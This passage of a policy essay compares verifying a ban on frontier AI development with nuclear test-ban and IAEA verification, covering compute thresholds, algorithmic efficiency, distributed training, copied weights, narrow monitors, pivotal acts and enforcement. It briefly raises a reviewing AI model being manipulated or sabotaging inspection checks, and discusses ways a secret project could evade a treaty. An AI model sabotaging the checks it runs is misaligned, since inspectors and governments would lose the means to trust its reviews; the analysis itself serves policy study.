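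Rewards might persuade more whistleblowers to come forward. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Asylum seems more important than money for a secret state project, where an informant risks prison or worse. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, but these need the government's cooperation and could take place only at declared organisations.

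Without that cooperation, intelligence agencies could still intercept messages, break into researchers' devices, and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Buying 29,000 H100s would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, and payments of that size are hard to keep out of every record. Data centres also need specialised components whose suppliers keep sales records. There is much less evidence to find if a government uses smuggled chips or ones it already owns.

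Agencies could also keep track of the most capable AI researchers and ask what had happened to any who dropped out of sight. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people with relevant skills, though his range runs from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Agencies could collect scientific publications too, as the IAEA does. A ban would make departures harder to interpret, at least at first. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, so thousands of researchers would be changing jobs at once for innocent reasons.

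### When AI agents do the research

If AI agents let 30 people do the work that took 287, the chance of exposure in the example above falls from 25 to 3 percent a year. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems at declared organisations far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

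Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that behaviour from its own copies, but whoever did so could become an informant.

AI agents also can't yet replace everyone at the site. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips and days, a 100-day run on 29,000 H100s would have about 1,370, or 14 a day. Software can recover from many of these, but some require a technician to clean an optical fibre or reconnect a cable. The technicians would know that the site existed and roughly how many chips it held, even if nobody told them what it was training.

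## Where does software's small physical footprint break the comparison?

The amount of material in a bomb depends mainly on physics, so the IAEA has kept the same significant quantity for plutonium for decades. More advanced designs use less material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, but a country that built one without testing it would be less certain that it worked.

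The computation needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find better methods, and the finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Both facts weaken a ban that relies on finding large data centers.

### The shrinking threshold

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the yearly gain is g, then after t years it takes

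C = C₀ / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. A 100-day run would then need about 135 H100s drawing 190 kilowatts, compared with 29,000 drawing 41 megawatts today. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate after 1945, a bomb would have needed 28 grams by 1948 instead of 6 kilograms.

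The rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The table applies three rates to the same 10^26 FLOP capability and compares the results with two limits in the MIRI draft treaty. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

| Yearly gain | Computation after three years | H100s for a 100-day run after three years | Years until it takes less than 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can do it in 100 days |
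|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,080 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 135 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for two weeks | 1.1 | 1.8 |

A sixtyfold gain seems unlikely to continue for three years. But even at the lowest rate, the capability falls under the draft's training limit in a little over four years.

Released models show the same trend. Epoch AI scores models on a single capability scale and estimates how much computation some of them took to train. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as much and scores 146. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier but took roughly an 86th of the computation. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and later developers can learn from earlier models,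 so this last comparison probably overstates the gain from better algorithms alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Two of the four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their limit at 10^27 FLOP, so both would have allowed all of those models.

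Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Negotiators who relied on such estimates would set the limit too high, and would believe that it stopped models that actually used far less computation than it allowed.

### Training spread over many sites

Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so a large training run no longer has to happen at one site. Barnett considers this one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

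Better algorithms and distributed training together make a large training run easier to hide. Dividing today's 10^26 FLOP run among sites of 16 H100s would take about 1,800 sites, which would be very hard to keep secret. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, matching that run after three years would take only nine sites, or eleven if splitting up the work added 30 percent to the computation. The MIRI draft would still count the sites as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected.

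Public demonstrations of distributed training began well below the scale of frontier models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a seventeenth of the MIRI limit. According to Barnett, frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods in 2026.

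Barnett suggests several responses. A treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a large model on them. It could also make owners declare smaller clusters, though this would require more intrusive inspections. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a skilled adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the people running the project. None of these would be as conclusive as finding one large building, but a distributed project has more owners, connections and maintenance staff, any of which could expose it.

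### Copied and published weights

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours.

A material balance can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the plant's stock. But someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing.

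It is also hard for a government to prove to a rival that it has deleted a dangerous model. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with the amount its enrichment plant should have produced. But training a model leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and the developer may have extracted another copy before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

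For this reason, Barnett wants restrictions to begin before anyone trains such a model. Once one has been trained, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it, including very small ones.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in an October 2026 entry. An August 2025 entry reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the frontier within a year.

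These models can already do harm. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If a published model proved catastrophically dangerous, no agreement could recall the downloaded copies. Judging by 2026, governments would have only a few months between the first dangerous closed model and a downloadable equivalent, unless they stopped others from training one.

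### Building on an existing model

A violator might not need to train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through further training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's training computation is 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than half of what the MIRI draft allows for further training, and 16 H100s could do it in 30 days at the speed assumed in the draft.

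The 1 percent figure describes ordinary fine-tuning. It doesn't show that so little training could make a harmless model dangerous, and developers are using more and more computation to improve finished models with reinforcement learning. But an open-weight model gives a secret project a head start, much as a stock of partly enriched uranium would help a bomb programme.

Developers can also take a shortcut through distillation, training a small model on a larger model's answers so that it can perform comparably with far less training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that distillation and better algorithms both make it harder to define frontier models by training computation.

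Developers can also let a finished model work on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this improves performance without additional training, so a training limit misses it. One published estimate equates the switch to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, with a tenfold increase in training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with the permitted 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25.

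Users must repeat the extra computation each time they run the model, which helps inspectors. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance required a lot of this computation, only large clusters could supply it, and a treaty would already monitor those. *Beyond Training* replies that the amount needed would fall as efficiency improved, so monitoring that identified capable models by their computation use would become outdated, as training limits do.

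### Research without a large facility

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to discover a better AI method. It covers 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. For each innovation, the study adds up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and records the speed of the hardware.

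The computing requirements were often tiny. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop on a machine with eight graphics processors. A single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation because they only rearranged calculations to run more efficiently, though some of these briefly needed a lot of hardware.

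Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a limit on computation would have prevented. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the amount of computation OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

These figures may understate what research takes. The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. The study also covers only published methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

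Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the amount also grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, the same as the MIRI limit on a whole training run. A limit that would have done little to slow research in the past might therefore slow it considerably now.

### Do better methods need large computers?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a ban could slow algorithmic progress. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of that period. The innovations they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Even when they added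 published estimates for other innovations, the total gain was less than 100 times.

They found a likely explanation when they compared models of different sizes. An LSTM, the type of model that Transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the size of 2023 models, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. With the other innovations, the estimated total reduction was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88 percent of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale.

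A ban on large training runs would therefore deny researchers much of the benefit of such methods. It could also prevent them from recognising the best ones, because a method that helps only in large models may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Scher cites developers at leading companies who say that many promising ideas fail at larger scale.

If gains depend on scale, the threshold should also fall more slowly as it gets lower. The first improvement might cut a 10^26 FLOP run to 10^25. The next would apply to a smaller run, where it would help less. If the threshold fell 2.1-fold a year, the capability in the earlier table would take ten years to come within reach of 16 H100s, compared with four years at sixfold.

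How reassuring this is depends on whether the pattern still holds. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the models they tested. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. Kaplan's account suggests that efficiency gains have since been large, although those gains came from a company with plenty of chips for experiments. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

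Diminishing returns to scale point the other way. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best. They use a standard formula for how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls with training computation C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Increasing computation from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.12 to 1.90. Another hundredfold increase lowers it only to 1.80, and no amount of computation brings it below 1.7. If this formula is a good guide to ability, a violator limited to 10^24 FLOP would still be close to the frontier. The paper acknowledges that a small difference in loss may correspond to a large difference in ability, and that models trained with reinforcement learning may not follow the formula. AI companies' continued investment in computing power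 suggests that they don't expect its advantages to disappear soon.

A ban could also work better if it took effect before anyone had built the most dangerous kind of system. The first developer to reach a capability has to find methods that work and pay for the failures, while later developers can read what others have published, start from open weights or use distillation. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 may be an example of this difference. Under an early ban, a secret project would have to do the expensive first part itself, with few chips and no outside help, rather than begin with someone else's results.

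### Lowering the limits

An obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the compute limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says regulators should be able to do so quickly, and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

This works only for a while, because clusters cannot get smaller than one chip. Suppose a treaty set its declaration threshold at 16 H100s and this was exactly low enough on the day it took effect. With sixfold yearly gains, the threshold would have to fall to fewer than three chips after a year and to a single chip after about 19 months. With threefold gains, it would reach a single chip after two and a half years. By then inspectors would be looking for individual processors, and eventually for ordinary gaming computers.

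A lasting ban would therefore have to slow the research as well. If a ban cut the effort to a tenth, the top of the range that Scher guesses, and progress fell in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain would become

6^0.1 ≈ 1.2

or 20 percent a year. The 16-chip threshold would then take 15 years to fall to one chip. That is probably optimistic, because a smaller field would duplicate less work and its remaining researchers might be unusually capable. AI systems could also replace some of the missing people. Even so, restricting research seems more important to a ban's survival than choosing exactly the right limit at the start.

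### Can inspectors verify a research ban?

Scher lists 28 measures that might help but doesn't settle which research a treaty should prohibit. Inspectors need a definition of prohibited research before they can look for violations. Work that makes a medical model cheaper to train might also make a dangerous one cheaper to train.

At declared companies, software could review code and experiment records and pass only suspicious cases to human inspectors. Auditors could also work at the companies full-time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors could test new models, because an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that someone had found a better method or broken the limit on computation.

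One of Scher's more promising proposals is to examine the training runs that a treaty allows. A secret group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but would want large computers to use it fully. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run on monitored chips, they could ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. This would keep the group from using the method on the world's largest clusters, though not on hidden chips.

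Scher regards hidden data centres as the most difficult challenge, because they can run both experiments and AI systems that replace human researchers. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of their training data. Many existing models already write code well, so this rule would restrict new models more than it would hinder secret projects that had kept old ones.

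Governments have tried to control dangerous ideas before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. AI research starts from a much more open position, because thousands of people know the current methods and many have published theirs. Scher also warns that governments could misuse research controls for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Staff interviews and reviews of large training runs would be easier to defend than a general power to read researchers' files.

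### Weapon design by computer

The test-ban treaty avoids the problem of policing research by permitting weapon design. It does not restrict or monitor the computers that countries use to design and maintain warheads. The US government's analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE I*, lists computer modelling among the permitted activities, along with the design, development and production of nuclear weapons. Negotiators considered banning preparations for a test but rejected the idea as unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify.

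India objected to this gap during the negotiations. It wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the central obligation so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. When the negotiators kept the word, India's representative complained that the treaty did not stop the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons (United Nations, 1996).

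The United States has relied heavily on simulation since it stopped explosive testing in 1992. One of its weapons laboratories now has El Capitan, which the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* calls the world's fastest supercomputer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) says El Capitan will help maintain old warheads and develop the W87-1 and W93.

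Yet simulation has not made tests irrelevant. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that simulations still depend on measurements from past underground explosions and become unreliable when a design differs too much from those tested. The Arms Control Association's article concludes that nuclear powers could not develop radically new weapons under the treaty, and that no state could have much confidence in a new two-stage thermonuclear design. The United States typically used about six tests to develop each new model, and France reportedly used 22. The treaty does less to prevent simple bombs, because a state with enough highly enriched uranium could build a basic design and be reasonably confident that it would work without ever testing it.

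The test ban can leave software unmonitored because a weapon designer eventually has to test a new design with an explosion, which seismic stations have a good chance of detecting. An AI developer can test a new method on a few chips. If the method also has to be tested in a large model, that training run is partly comparable to a nuclear test, and a ban on such runs would hold back secret research. But better algorithms keep reducing the size of the run that inspectors need to find, whereas the smallest explosion that seismic stations can detect doesn't get larger each year.

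Weapons computers also create a direct problem for an AI ban. Livermore plans to use El Capitan for AI as well, including assistants trained on classified data. A register of the world's AI chips would be incomplete without such machines, and Barnett expects governments to resist inspections of sensitive military sites. The test-ban treaty never had to overcome that resistance because it gives foreign inspectors no right to see what a weapons laboratory computes.

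## Can narrow sensors and human inspectors do the job without a superhuman AI?

The test-ban organisation's seismometers record ground motion, and its software and analysts work out the cause. The analysts don't need to know what weapons laboratories compute. Some writers on AI risk doubt that such simple means could police a ban on AI development, and would give the job to an AI more capable than any human. The alternative is to use narrow monitors: detectors, human teams or AI tools that recognise specified signs without general superhuman ability.

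### From sensor to state

The CTBTO's software produces lists of events after one, four and six hours, and analysts then review the last list. The analysts correct arrival times, separate signals that the software mixed up, reject false events and look for events it missed.

Governments, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Under the treaty's protocol, the organisation's results are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" (CTBTO, 2023). A government that distrusts the analysts can examine the raw data, to which every member state has full access (CTBTO, *International Data Centre*).

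The analysts change a great deal. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million events in the six-hour lists from June 1999 to May 2023. Analysts saved 945,000 events over the same period, of which 760,000 met the stricter conditions for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The gap between the first two figures understates the number of rejections, because analysts also add events. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, put these additions at 17 to 21 percent. If a fifth of the saved events were additions, then

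kept from the software's list = 0.8 × 945,000 = 756,000

rejected = 1,270,000 − 756,000 = 514,000, or about 40 percent

Most of the added events are below magnitude 4, where a small or decoupled explosion would also fall.

The one-hour list is even less reliable. In the ten-year dataset used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), more than 58 percent of the list's 587,407 events had no match in the analysts' bulletin. One reason is that the software considers only the stations that detected something, while analysts also consider which stations should have detected the event but didn't.

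Cohen and colleagues built this reasoning into a classifier and set it to keep 95 percent of the real events. It removed 59 percent of the false events, compared with 30 percent for a simple version without the reasoning and 72 percent for a more complex method that used the same clues. But losing 5 percent of real events would mean discarding nearly 1,300 a year, so such a classifier is safer for deciding what analysts examine first than for deleting anything.

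The CTBTO is giving machine learning a larger role. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its member states' technical working group has approved a program called NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains the stations' detections, using probabilities learned largely from bulletins that analysts have already checked. For about a year, to July 2019, it ran alongside the older software, which found 70 percent of the events in the final bulletin. NET-VISA found 86 percent, but more than half of the events it proposed did not make it into that bulletin.

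A program that learns from ordinary events could miss an unusual one. NET-VISA gives higher scores to events in places that have had earthquakes before, so its developers checked how it handled North Korea's 2013 test. The unusual location lowered the event's score by about 13 points, but it was still over 800. An AI inspectorate would need to test its software on disguised training runs in a similar way.

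More sensitive software can also create more work than people can handle. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested a program that analyses waveforms directly, and compared its results with a reference list that included aftershocks recorded by a denser network in the United States. At its most sensitive setting, the program found 33 percent of the reference events, while the analysts' bulletin contained 9 percent. But only 14 percent of the program's events were in the reference list, though some of the others may have been real events that the list had missed. The CTBTO's analysts could hardly check so many, since Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20 percent of the existing workload exceeds the team's capacity.

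### Rules that a simple instrument can check

Seismometers can monitor the test ban because it prohibits nuclear explosions, which shake the ground. The treaty's wider aim is to hold back the development of better nuclear weapons, and explosions are a measurable proxy for that. If an AI ban likewise used measurable proxies for dangerous development, such as the number of chips, monitoring those proxies wouldn't require an understanding of AI research.

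The MIRI draft treaty does this with its limits on training computation and undeclared chips. An inspector who found 20 H100s in an undeclared building would have found a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A simple rule like this also prohibits some harmless work.

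Baker is the main advocate of learning from nuclear verification in this way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his view that AI verification could become manageable if it focused on things inspectors can check, such as chips, and if governments prepared methods and institutions in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an even narrower job for inspectors. Chips would report remotely, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the reporting.

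*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the case against relying on narrow sensors and human inspectors. Arms control depends on physical measurements that experts on each side can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens, and attempts to explain what happens inside a model haven't yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous" models, because inspectors would have to agree on which models are dangerous, but a much weaker one to a limit on the number of chips.

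Proxies work only when the forbidden activity can't happen without them. If dangerous progress can come from an idea or a small experiment, someone has to judge the content of research. Scher, who works on how to verify a ban, concedes that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

### Pivotal acts

The idea of a superhuman monitor comes partly from writing on pivotal acts, single actions meant to end the danger from unsafe AI. In one version, the first group to build a very powerful AI uses it to run a worldwide control system that stops anyone from building another. If that AI were superintelligent, the system would pose the same danger it was supposed to remove. Others have therefore suggested combining narrow neural networks that detect particular kinds of activity.

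Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a well-known writer on pivotal acts, has also argued for a ban that governments could monitor without a superhuman AI. In TIME in March 2023, he called on them to close the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computation allowed in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. The essay Keep the Future Human would ban superintelligence but allow many narrow AI systems and passive question-answering ones, so inspectors would still have useful tools.

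A contribution to *A path to human autonomy*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, argues instead that general AI will be easier to build than superhuman specialised tools, because an agent that keeps learning has an enormous advantage over a tool designed by people. It also calls global cooperation to stop AI "effectively impossible".

The first argument matters only if monitoring needs superhuman tools. NET-VISA is useful even though more than half of its proposals fail, because people check them. The second argument is more serious. The test-ban network has facilities in 89 countries, each of which had to agree to host them. A ban on AI would also need governments' permission for meters and inspections, while a pivotal act would not. The superhuman AI in these plans would therefore serve mainly to replace governments' consent, and only secondarily to improve detection.

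### Three cases

The need for human or AI judgement depends on what inspectors are looking for. Suppose they have a screening tool that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent candidates. The candidate numbers in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Target | Innocent candidates | False alarms | How to settle an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-chip training run | 1,000 large data centres | 10 | Chip records and a visit |
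| 100-chip project | 100,000 buildings with enough power | 1,000 | Search of the building |
| Theoretical paper | 50,000 papers a year | 500 | Expert judgement of the content |

**A 100,000-chip run.** Such a run would pass the MIRI limit in about three hours. Inspectors at a declared site would need to know only whether the chips were training, and could ignore what the model was for. The five-minute power test by Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in simulation, with 1 percent false alarms. If inspectors waited for three alarms in a row, and the tests were independent, they would detect

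0.96³ ≈ 88 percent

of runs within 15 minutes, when a run this size would have used 9 percent of the permitted computation. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million attempts. The real rate would be higher, because work that looks like training for five minutes may well look like it for fifteen. Disguised runs would take longer to detect. Even so, this is a job for a meter and a small team, and the meter would reveal how busy the site was without exposing the model's weights.

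Baker and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. If a project's 100 chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors have to check only that the declaration is correct, and chip logs could reveal the training. If the chips are in an undeclared building, they have no instruments attached, and the site is too small for satellites to pick out.

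Electricity records might produce a list of suspects, but searching 1,000 innocent premises would be far more intrusive than making ten visits to data centres. Under the MIRI draft, each search could be short, because inspectors would only have to look for chips. A ban on research would also require them to read files. Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge accepted by the host country. He thinks searches could work because researchers usually record their ideas and experiments. He also proposes sting operations, for example to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project. These ordinary police methods depend on having a suspect.

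A theoretical paper on a new training method can be written without using any chips, so sensors have nothing to measure. Software could look for certain topics or authors, but these are poor proxies for danger. Scher suggests that researchers in sensitive fields register their plans and submit results for review before publication, with automated classifiers to speed up the process. He admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a precedent for holding back publication, as it lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

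By the table's figures, reviewers would wrongly hold up 500 papers a year, and they would see only what researchers chose to submit. A superhuman AI might judge those papers better than people could, but it couldn't detect an idea in a private notebook without far more intrusive surveillance powers. Reviews of large training runs could still catch the idea later.

### AI tools for inspectors

Limited AI could make the search for small projects less intrusive. Suppose three tools examine the 100,000 buildings in the table, one using satellite images, one electricity records and one trade records. Each recognises 90 percent of secret sites and wrongly passes 5 percent of other buildings. If inspectors search only the buildings that pass all three, and the tools' errors are independent, then

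innocent buildings searched = 100,000 × 0.05³ ≈ 13

secret sites found = 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent

Thirteen searches are much easier to justify than 1,000. In practice the errors would overlap, because a hospital with a large computer room might look suspicious in both the images and the electricity records. A project that used smuggled chips might leave nothing in the trade records. Inspectors could also search some buildings that looked suspicious on only two tests, but this would produce more false alarms.

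AI could also help to review research at declared organisations. Besides software that screens their code, Scher proposes classifiers that would scan users' requests to AI models and the models' responses, to catch AI agents doing forbidden research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect other prohibited uses. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but hard to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers cover everything. Users could disguise their requests. Running a model also takes few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

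Spotting a new training algorithm in a company's code is not a narrow task, because the screening program would have to understand AI research. A program that did this well might also be able to do some AI research itself. It wouldn't have to be superhuman, and the MIRI draft allows existing models to keep running, so inspectors could use one of those. But Scher also wants to stop the spread of models that can do AI research, so the inspectorate would have to tightly control its own tools. He warns that a reviewing model might be manipulated or might try to sabotage the checks. The United States and China could each run their own reviewing model on the same code and have human experts examine any differences in the results.

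Governments will also want to know why a program has flagged a site. Cohen and colleagues faced this problem in test-ban monitoring, where experts must be able to explain their decisions. Their more transparent classifier removed fewer false events than the best one. An AI inspectorate could use a more accurate but less transparent classifier to choose which sites to visit, where an error would mean a wasted trip. To accuse a government, it would need evidence that other governments' experts could check for themselves.

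## What happens after a violation is detected?

Governments aren't obliged to act on evidence, even when experts accept it. Under both nuclear treaties, committees of member states decide how to respond, and they weigh alliances and trade as well as the facts.

### Votes and vetoes

If the test-ban treaty were in force, a government that suspected a nuclear test could ask the other state for an explanation or go straight to requesting an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. An abstention would therefore have the same effect as a vote against, and 22 abstentions could stop the inspection. If inspectors found a violation, the member states could suspend the violator's treaty rights, recommend sanctions or take the case to the United Nations.

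The IAEA's procedure is already in use and has a lower voting threshold. A simple majority of those voting on its 35-member Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw technical help. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but this requires nine of its 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

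| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | An appeal, without sanctions |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | The Board put off reporting the finding |

An on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The same share of the IAEA's Board would be 21 votes, and under that rule the Board could not have acted against Syria in 2011 or Iran in 2025. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

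The MIRI draft treaty models its inspections of suspected sites on that convention but reverses the voting rule. Scher and colleagues require consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Other countries would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. To check on each other, the United States and China would rely mainly on inspectors already stationed at declared sites and on their own intelligence services. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries all its information.

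### What happened to the accused states

The Security Council responded to the 1993 report on North Korea by asking the country to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. The freeze held for about eight years, until the deal collapsed over US accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

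The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea after the nuclear test of October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA Board's report. By 2025, outside analysts estimated that North Korea had about 60 nuclear weapons. The sanctions have become harder to enforce because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked violations in March 2024.

The UN Security Council took no action against Syria. Russia and China had voted against the IAEA Board's referral, and either could have vetoed a resolution. No one enforced the Board's decision, and the IAEA closed the case in 2026 because a new Syrian government cooperated.

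The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 without evidence of a current violation. The Security Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in November 2002, but inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, and the two governments failed to win support for a second resolution. They had also bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, after it obstructed inspections. The inspectors left before that attack and did not return for almost four years, so governments lacked recent inspection evidence when they needed it in 2002.

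Iran has faced almost every kind of response to a violation. UN sanctions began in 2006. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, later destroyed many of its centrifuges. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

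The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a single veto of continued relief was enough to restore them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the procedure could not make every government apply the sanctions.

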